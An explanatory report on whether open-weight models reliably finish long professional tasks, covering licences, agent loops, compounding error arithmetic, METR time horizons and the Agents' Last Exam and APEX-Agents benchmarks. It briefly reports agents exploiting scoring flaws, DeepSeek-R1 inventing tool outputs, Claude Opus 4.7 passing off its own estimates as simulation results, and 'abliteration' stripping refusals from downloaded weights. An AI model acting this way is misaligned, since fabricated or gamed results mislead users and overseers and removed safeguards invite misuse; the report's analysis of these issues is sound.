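# Whether open-weight models can reliably complete long, multi-step professional tasks

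## Open-weight models, long tasks and reliability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Amazon released a large open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

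Developers now offer both open-weight and closed models for work that would take a skilled person hours or days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document released with that model's weights, describes long engineering sessions with little human oversight. Amazon (2026) says Ergo can carry out long, multi-step tasks by itself. In an outside assessment, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A firm that wants to hand over a job also needs to know whether the model would finish the same kind of job next week and the week after. Reliability matters for safety too, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have already copied.

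### What a weight release contains

Amazon published Ergo on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The release consists of weight files, a model card and a licence, and free programs such as vLLM can load the files and run the model as a service. Mint reports three versions of the weights, which store each number in sixteen bits (BF16), about eight (MXFP8) or about four (MXFP4, the default). Even the smallest version fills 626 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, so in practice running the model requires access to data-centre hardware.

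Full open source also gives the recipient the material needed to rebuild the program and the right to use the result for any purpose. For an AI model, that material would include the training data and training code. Amazon has released neither for Ergo, as International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) points out. People who download Ergo can change it, but they cannot retrace how Amazon made it or check whether the training data contained questions from a test on which it scored well.

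The terms in Amazon's *LICENSE.md* also fall short of open source. KIberblick explains that users may run Ergo commercially, modify it, redistribute it and sell it, but a company that hosts it for others needs a separate contract once its whole corporate group takes in $20 million over twelve months, even if little of that comes from hosting. Every user must also follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. Moonshot sets similar conditions for its newest model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a $20 million threshold for hosts and a requirement that very large products show the model's name in their interface. Moonshot introduced the naming rule in July 2025, when it added it to the otherwise permissive MIT licence for an earlier model, as Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

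Downloading a model's weights gives a user more control over how it runs than buying access through a cloud service. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated a Z.ai model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, choosing the hardware, number format and settings. It used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. To measure the full ability of three of those closed models, CAISI used versions unavailable to the public, with system-level safeguards switched off.

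Anyone with the weights and enough hardware has the same freedom as CAISI. For example, an accounting firm can keep its clients' files on its own machines and fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own examples. It can also keep using one version for years, whereas a customer of a closed model can use a version only as long as the developer keeps it in service. CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can also circumvent its safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse. Amazon's policy forbids this for Ergo, but KIberblick found altered copies on Hugging Face one day after the release.

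Organizations that run an open-weight model themselves are responsible for running it correctly. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a configuration error before relying on its own installation. With a closed service, the developer does this work for the customer.

### The models and their rivals

The large open-weight models in the table below whose sizes are published all use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts per token. In each layer, Ergo activates 8 of 256, plus one that every token shares. A model's total number of parameters determines how much storage and memory it needs, while the number active for each token determines most of the computation per token.

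Moonshot tends to release a model as a paid service before posting the weights. SemiAnalysis dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July, and Willison noted the weights on 27 July. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelve days. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The dates for the two newest closed rivals come from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

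| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters (active per token) | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | by July 2026 | — | open weights, licence — | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | — | open weights, licence — | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | by 21 August 2026 | — | open weights, licence — | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026, weights 27 July | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Kimi K3 License | Moonshot AI, Willison |
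| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026, weights 4 November | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro licence | Moonshot AI, Metro Libre |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | Amazon Ergo Open-Weights License | Amazon, KIberblick |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI and Anthropic | by July 2026 | — | closed | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | by July 2026 | — | closed | Moonshot AI |
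| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | — | closed | AFP |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | — | closed | Reuters |

The closed models used for comparison change quickly. In July Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. By December Amazon was listing GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the previous generation and comparing Ergo with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A statement that an open-weight model "matches closed models" therefore means little without a date and the names of the models.

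### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To do a job, it has to work as an agent, in a loop run by software called a harness. The harness sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a calculation. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

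Suppose an analyst gives an agent a folder of a company's annual and quarterly filings and asks what a share is worth. The agent lists the files, opens the latest annual report and finds the income statement. It copies revenue into a spreadsheet, works out the cash the business will generate, discounts it to a present value, subtracts debt, divides by the number of shares and writes a memo. With searching, checking and formatting, this could easily take a hundred steps.

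Suppose one of the early steps goes wrong. The company had revenue of $2,000 million this year and $1,600 million last year, but it prints last year's column first, and the agent copies the $1,600 million. Cash flow is 10% of revenue, so the agent gets $160 million instead of $200 million. With cash flow growing at 4% a year and a discount rate of 9%, the value of the business is next year's cash flow divided by 0.05. The agent gets $3,328 million instead of $4,160 million. After subtracting debt of $1,160 million and dividing by 100 million shares, it reports $21.68 a share instead of the correct $30.00.

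An input that was 20% too low produced a share price 28% too low, because the company's estimated value fell while the debt subtracted from it stayed the same. If the shares trade at $25, the memo recommends selling when the filings support buying. Every step after the error was correct given its input, no tool returned an error message, and the spreadsheet balances. The memo also matches the spreadsheet, so the agent could find the mistake only by going back to the filing.

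The harness affects how often this happens, because it determines which tools the model has and which parts of the record are still available to it after hours of work. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the record, and instructs developers to return that reasoning to the model at each turn. A harness that drops the reasoning runs the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

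The effect of the test set-up on a score varies. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, Kimi K3 scored almost the same with the company's own harness (72.9) as with Anthropic's Claude Code (73.7). Results from separate testers can differ more. GLM-5.3 scored 41.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, in the table ITHome printed when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, but 36.9 in Amazon's own run. The model was nominally the same, so the five-point difference comes from the set-up or from chance.

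A test of a closed model measures the service a customer gets, which can be weaker than the model itself. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, 35% of the tasks triggered a fallback, in which the service stops answering with the requested model. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable's score.

### Reliability and the compounding of errors

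Reliability means repeated success on the same kind of task, so one good result is little evidence of it. Amazon shows a complete chess game, with every rule of play and a computer opponent, that Ergo wrote from a 31-word prompt with no human help. This proves that Ergo can write such a game, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often similar prompts would produce a correct one.

An average score can also mislead, especially when it gives partial credit. CAISI's PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7. A model could get that score by porting about four programs in ten perfectly and failing on the rest, or by passing about four tests in ten on every program, which would leave the user without a single working program. In the valuation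 example, a memo that recommends the wrong trade might well meet eighteen of a marker's twenty criteria, such as those for layout, formulas and sources.

A pass rate avoids this by counting only the attempts that meet every requirement. This makes it a stricter measure, and on long tasks it can be much lower because each step adds a chance of failure. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier steps, and the job fails if any step fails, then the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*.

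| Success per step | 100 steps all succeed | 250 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 78% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising per-step success to 99.9%, a tenth of the error rate, extends that to about 693 steps. Nobody would notice this improvement in a short conversation, but it can decide whether an agent is of any use for a day's work. Finishing a task dependably requires a much lower error rate than finishing it half the time. To complete 250 steps nine times in ten, an agent can fail only about one step in 2,400. METR, a research organisation, measures a related quantity called the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model's predicted success drops to a stated rate.

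Real agents do not follow this formula closely, mainly because they can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of getting through 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as making a tenth as many errors. But the agent can only repair a mistake if something signals that it made one. A programmer's agent can run its code and see a test fail, while the agent that copied last year's revenue gets no such signal.

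The steps are not independent either. Some jobs are easier than others for a given model. Suppose a model never errs on half of its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step jobs, well above the 37% from the formula, because its errors are concentrated in the same jobs. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. A wrong assumption stays in the record, the agent reads it again at each turn, and later decisions build on it, so one error makes the next more likely. The formula is best used as a warning that long tasks require very low error rates. Nobody can use it to turn a published score into a per-step error rate without knowing how errors cluster and how many get repaired.

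### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe an agent's results over several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the pass rate, which is why developers often label it pass@1.

If an agent has a 43% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, three attempts all fail with probability 0.57³, or about 19%, so pass@3, the chance of at least one success, is 81%. The same agent's pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 0.43³, or 8%. With ten attempts, pass@10 is above 99% and pass^10 is about one in 5,000.

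Whether pass@k or pass^k matters depends on who checks the work and how much harm a failure does. A programmer with a good automatic test can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes, so pass@k is close to what the programmer experiences. The same is true of an intruder who needs only one way into a network and loses little by failing. A finance department that closes its accounts every month needs every run to be right and may have no easy way to tell a good run from a bad one, so pass^k is the relevant measure for it.

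Applying this arithmetic to a benchmark average is usually wrong, because a model's chance of success can differ from job to job. In results printed by ITHome, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 43.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of professional jobs, but that doesn't mean it has a 43% chance on each job. It might succeed every time on 43% of the jobs and never on the rest, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 would both be 43%. If it had an 80% chance on half the jobs and a 6% chance on the other half, the average would again be 43%, but pass@3 would be 58% and pass^3 would be 26%. If attempts are independent and each job has its own fixed chance, an average of 43% puts pass^3 between 8% and 43%, and pass@3 between 43% and 81%. Where a model falls in these ranges matters to its user, because if it always fails on the same jobs, a firm can learn to keep those jobs for its staff.

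Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, were far from the uniform case. The benchmark tests short answers rather than long work, but Moonshot ran each question five times and reported both the average score and pass@5. Without tools, the model averaged 29.8% and had a pass@5 of 39.0%. If it had had a 29.8% chance of solving each question on every attempt, it would have solved 83% of them at least once in five attempts. Instead, it failed most questions on all five attempts and was right about three times in four on those it solved at least once. Pass^5, the share of questions solved on all five attempts, can be at most 27.5%, because each of the other questions counted in pass@5 accounts for at least one success, but its actual value can't be calculated from these two figures.

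Even this much information is scarce for long tasks. Amazon introduced Ergo with a table of pass@1 figures, rubric scores and Elo ratings (which rank models by comparing their outputs), but no measure of repeated success. A low pass@1 still limits repeated success, because pass^k can never exceed it. On Ultra Long Horizon, a set of tasks in an internal benchmark built from work across Amazon's businesses, Ergo has a pass@1 of 20.5%, the best of the eight open-weight models in the table, with Kimi K3.1 Pro next at 13.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 72.6%. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of three successes in a row on one of these tasks would be between 1% and 20.5% for Ergo, and between 38% and 72.6% for Fable. Amazon wrote the tasks and ran the test itself, so the exact values need independent confirmation, but the two ranges do not overlap.

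## METR's time horizons for open-weight models

A pass rate such as Ergo's 20.5% depends on which tasks the tester chose, and it doesn't show how long a job the model can handle. The nonprofit METR estimates that length by comparing models with people. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models as having no company involvement.

### From human times to a curve

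*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person, so it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

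METR then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and a program scores each run. People review suspicious runs in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. For a task of length *t*, the predicted chance of success is

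*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives a success rate of 80%.

The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But a slow agent can spend all night on a task that would take a person an hour, so Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 working through long engineering sessions can't be converted into a time horizon.

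### The open-weight models METR has measured

METR's first reports on open-weight models covered DeepSeek's V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) compared V3 with human experts on six machine-learning research problems. Given eight hours per problem, V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* gave R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, a 50% horizon of 35 minutes on a set of 76 tasks; V3's was just under 33 minutes. METR placed R1 roughly level with the leading models of September 2024.

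METR's estimate of V3's horizon fell to 18 minutes on its next suite, the 170-task Time Horizon 1.0. R1's 35 minutes came from the earlier suite, so it isn't comparable with later results. The table below uses only METR's estimates from the 170-task suite and pairs each open-weight model with closed models released in the same month. GPT-oss-120b is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Closed model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
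|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 min | 25 s | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 19 min | 3 min |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | 56 s | o1-preview | 22 min | 5 min |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 4 min | o1 | 41 min | 6 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min | Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 21 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 7 min | GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 27 min |
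| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
| | | | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |

Open-weight and closed models both improved quickly over these seventeen months. From December 2024 onwards, the closed models' 50% horizons were two to five times as long as those of open-weight models released around the same time. Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released nine months earlier, which had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on the same suite.

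These estimates are rough. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction, which would put Kimi K2 Thinking between half an hour and two hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a 95% interval of 81 to 411 minutes. The ranges overlap, but METR considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual values, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

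The set-up may also have lowered the open-weight models' scores. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it needs a hosting company that doesn't retain data, and it ran Kimi K2 Thinking through a host called Novita AI. If a host runs a model badly, the model scores lower. R1 was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't call tools natively when METR tested it, so METR had it write commands as marked blocks of text. Less than a week of adjusting the harness noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks.

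But the harness didn't cause all of R1's failures. METR saw the model invent the output of tools it had never called and repeatedly fail to debug its own code. METR thought basic post-training for agent work could improve R1 considerably.

### No open-weight model in the newer suite

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were no longer available or needed a different harness, and others because they were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. None of the open-weight models in the table has a value on the new suite. Between February and May 2026 METR added only closed models, and in early September its tracker still listed Kimi K2 Thinking as the most recent open-weight addition. The tracker did not include Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which were already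 available.

The change of suite also means that Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, measured on the old suite, can't be compared directly with a newer closed model's horizon. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on the new suite, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to Kimi K2 Thinking on the old suite, rose only from 56 to 60 minutes, so Kimi's estimate might not have changed much either. The leading closed models have since moved much further ahead. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months after Kimi K2 Thinking, reached about 12 hours on the new suite.

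### What the curve predicts for longer tasks

The 50% and 80% horizons determine the whole curve. For Kimi K2 Thinking, β is about 0.88, and the chance of success on a four-hour task is 1 / (1 + (240/58)^0.88), or 22%. The table below shows the same calculation for the two closed models released that month.

| Human time for the task | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
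| 12 minutes | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 49% | 70% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 57% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 22% | 43% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 13% | 30% | 43% |

Some online discussions give Kimi K2 Thinking an 80% horizon of 15 minutes instead of 12, possibly because they confuse it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose value is 15. Using 15 minutes would make the curve steeper and lower the predicted success rates to 19% at four hours and 10% at eight. With either figure, the model would fail most four-hour tasks.

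The 80% horizon is usually the better guide for a firm that wants to delegate work, because someone has to check the results and redo the failures. Suppose checking takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the task, the checker catches every failure, and nothing in a failed attempt can be reused. At 50% success, the firm spends 25% of the original time on checking and 50% on redoing failures, so it saves 25%. At 80% success, it saves 55%. On four-hour tasks, using Kimi K2 Thinking would take slightly longer than doing the work by hand, because each task would need an hour of checking and an average of 3.1 hours of repeat work.

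These savings disappear if checking is harder than that. METR points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Its data can't show how long a task models can complete that reliably. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

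Even the 80% horizon is less certain than it looks, because METR doesn't estimate it separately. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to a model's results on all tasks, so better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, and some of that difference may come from the shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable alternative assumptions lower recent models' 50% horizons and often raise their 80% horizons. Those changes would narrow the gap between the two, and mostly stay within METR's wide error bars.

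### Running an open-weight model twice

If an open-weight model is cheap enough, a user could make up for its lower success rate by running it again. *louismegatron's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, argues that Chinese models could match the leading American ones on METR's tasks "by simply running twice", and still cost less. It takes the open-weight model's chance of success, *p*, from METR's curve and calculates the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds (pass@2) as 1 − (1 − *p*)².

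The calculations roughly support the claim. On tasks of 2 hours 53 minutes, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% chance of success, the curve puts Kimi K2 Thinking at 28%. Two independent attempts would raise that to 48%. At Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Kimi has a 20% chance, which two attempts would raise only to 35%. Kimi would need four attempts to pass 50%, and louismegatron acknowledged that this pair of models was an exception.

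But the 28% is an average over different tasks, so pass@2 could be anywhere between 28% and 48%.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how inaccurate the formula can be for real tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%. The formula then predicts 75% after two attempts, but the actual figure would be about 58%. More attempts could raise it to only about 67%, unless GPT-5 could occasionally solve some of the tasks it failed every time in METR's tests.

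A reader raised this objection in the discussion printed with *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, and louismegatron checked METR's results for individual tasks. Those results showed that beyond a certain length, Kimi almost always failed tasks that the closed models could sometimes complete. The author accepted that the method was flawed and that more attempts would help little on those tasks, but still expected repetition to help on tasks that both models were capable of completing. That narrower claim is plausible, but closed models would also improve with a second attempt.

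Repeated attempts also help only if someone can pick out the successful one, as louismegatron acknowledges in a caveat about easily verified work. METR has a scoring program for every task, but a user who can't tell a good result from a bad one has to pick at random. If two attempts each have a 28% chance of success, a random pick is right 28% of the time, the same as a single attempt. When a person has to check both results by hand, their time matters more than the price of the second run.

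### Which work the tasks cover

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, needs no knowledge of a particular company, and can be scored by a program. Office work is often messier, and in the original study agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance also dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human completion times come from people new to the task. An employee who already knows the project might finish a "one-hour" task much sooner, so a 58-minute horizon may correspond to less than 58 minutes of that employee's work.

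Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread the screen. If that ratio held for Kimi K2 Thinking, its horizon for such work would be about 35 to 90 seconds. Many office jobs involve clicking through programs in this way, although an agent can sometimes work on the files directly.

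The suite also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original data, and METR counts another 14 of eight hours or more. The predictions for Kimi K2 Thinking at four and eight hours therefore depend on few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

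METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest closed models precisely. It calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and in May 2026 it could put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon only at "likely at least 16 hours". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. An open-weight model with a horizon of a few hours would fall well within the range of the newer suite, so METR could measure it more precisely than it can measure the leading closed models.

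## Finished professional jobs in Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents

METR's tasks are mostly software work, but two benchmarks from 2026, Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents, test agents on jobs from other professions. An agent passes a job only if its result meets every requirement. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores close to the best closed models on both benchmarks, although its APEX-Agents score comes from its developer, Moonshot. Every model fails more than half of the jobs in Agents' Last Exam.

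### How Agents' Last Exam works

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley built *Agents' Last Exam* with more than 250 professionals (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). Contributors uploaded projects they had already completed, which had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened the proposals, and engineers turned the accepted ones into automatic tests. A committee of experts then checked the reference answers and the scoring limits. To choose the fields, the team started from the US government's classification of occupations and left out work that isn't mainly digital. That gave 55 sub-industries in 13 groups, from finance and law to radiology, manufacturing and film effects. The benchmark had 1,490 tasks by June 2026, but only 150 were public.

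Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, with the professional software already installed. The agent receives a written description, a folder of input files and an empty folder for its results. It can run commands, write code and edit files, and it has 14 tools for using the mouse, keyboard and screen. It can't open the folder that holds the reference answers. After five hours the harness stops the agent, and the scoring program grades whatever is in the results folder.

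The scoring program gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1. Most tasks start with a gate, a basic condition such as "the file opens without an error", and an attempt that fails it gets zero. The program then compares the result with the reference. Ordinary code does the scoring for 93% of the published task designs. The others mostly involve images or video, and for these an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result. An attempt counts towards the pass rate only if it gets full credit.

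### One task from instruction to score

One of the published tasks is about injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a mould. Engineers simulate the process before they commit to a mould, because changing the mould afterwards is expensive.

The agent receives a project for the simulation program Moldex3D, with the shape of a four-cavity mould and the material already defined. A second file lists the process settings, and a third is an empty template for the results. The agent has to apply the settings and simulate how the plastic fills the mould, packs under pressure, cools and warps. It must then enter the pressures, clamping force, times, volume and weight in the template.

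The scoring program first rejects a results file that is missing, malformed or empty. It then accepts each number that is within 1% of the value from a hidden reference simulation. If the numbers are poor, the saved project files can earn a little credit.

Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, attempted the task in Claude Code. It got through the set-up and submitted a results file, but the numbers didn't reliably come from a finished simulation, and some were its own estimates. Although the attempt scored 0.476, an engineer couldn't safely use any of the file, because nothing in it would distinguish the simulated values from the guesses. The engineer would have to run the simulation again.

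### The leaderboard in late 2026

Version 1.1 of the benchmark uses 122 public tasks. The table below gives selected results as of 23 November from *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark. The numbers of passes are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Partial score | Total running time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
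| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 56 | 45.9% | 77.4% | 157 h | 10.2 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Kimi Code | 53 | 43.4% | 74.4% | 61 h | 8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 53 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 177 h | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 52 | 42.6% | 73.1% | 80 h | 5.1 million |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Kimi Code | 43 | 35.2% | 63.0% | 108 h | 7.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 37 | 30.3% | 48.4% | 78 h | 3.1 million |
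| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | ZCode | 32 | 26.2% | 54.4% | 111 h | 17.4 million |

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 53 of the 122 tasks, the same number as Opus 5.5 and three fewer than the leader. That difference is too small to rank the models by. If the tasks are a fair sample of such work, Kimi's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 52%. The result is close to the 43.2% that Moonshot itself reported, but it may not be independent confirmation. Snorkel AI describes the entries as submissions, so the organisers may not have run the model.

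The top of the table has since changed. A newer summary on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page for the archived first version shows GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro would now be fifth at best, five tasks behind the leader. Alibaba releases the weights of only some Qwen models, and it is unconfirmed whether Qwen 4 is one of them.

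Open-weight models were much further behind when the benchmark came out in June. Sun and colleagues ran about a dozen models in the same harness, OpenClaw. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 12.4% of the tasks, followed by GLM-5.1 with 11.5% and Kimi K2.6 with 9.2%. GPT-5.5 passed 21.1%.

Part of the rise since June comes from the change of version. Kimi K3 passed 28.3% of the tasks in version 1 and 35.2% in version 1.1, while Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and 43.4%. On version 1 alone, the best open-weight result in the report's earlier table of releases rose from DeepSeek's 12.4% to Kimi K3's 28.3%, partly with a different harness. Open-weight models have clearly improved, but by less than a comparison of 12.4% with 43.4% suggests.

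### Pass rate and partial score

The partial score is the average of the 0-to-1 scores over all tasks, so it includes credit for failed attempts. It can rank models differently from the pass rate. GPT-5.6 Sol passes five more tasks than GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 has the higher partial score because it gets further on the tasks it fails.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's partial score of 74.4% combines full credit on 53 tasks with an average of about 55% on the 69 it failed. Some of those failures may need only a small correction from a person, while others will need redoing, like the mould simulation. The average can't show how many of each there are.

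Developers don't always report the same measure. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 75.8 for a Google model in November and 43.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's figure is an averaged partial score, while Moonshot's is a pass rate. Kimi's partial score on the leaderboard is 74.4, so almost all of the 33-point gap comes from the difference in measure. Google had reported a pass rate of 39.5 for Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier. OpenAI's 52.7 for GPT-5.6 also appears to be a partial score, since Sol has a partial score of 53.6% and a pass rate of 30.6% on version 1.

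### Running time and cost

Kimi K3.1 Pro took an average of 30 minutes per task, compared with 39 for GPT-6 Astra, 77 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 87 for Opus 5.5. These times depend on the harness and the speed of the service as well as the model, so a firm that runs Kimi on its own hardware could get quite different times.

The November table for version 1.1 doesn't include costs, but the archived table for version 1 estimates them. Running the whole set with Kimi K3 in Kimi Code cost $606, and with Opus 5.5 it cost $1,340. Kimi passed fewer tasks, so the fairer comparison is the cost per pass, which comes to about $14 for Kimi and $23 for Opus. (The page advertises 147 tasks, but its percentages fit the 152 in the paper, and these figures use 152.)

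Some closed models are cheaper than either. GPT-6 Sol passed more tasks than Kimi K3 at about $6.50 per pass. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost about $35 per pass, so open weights don't guarantee a low cost. None of these figures includes the cost of checking which results are right. At a 28% pass rate, a person has to check about seven jobs to find two good ones, and on work that took the original expert days, the checking could easily cost more than $14.

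### How APEX-Agents works

The tasks in APEX-Agents come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts, released the benchmark in January 2026. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of professionals acted out 33 projects, taking roles such as partner and analyst while one of them played the customer. Each team worked for five to ten days, sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets, reports and slides. The projects averaged 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks based on these files, 160 for each profession.

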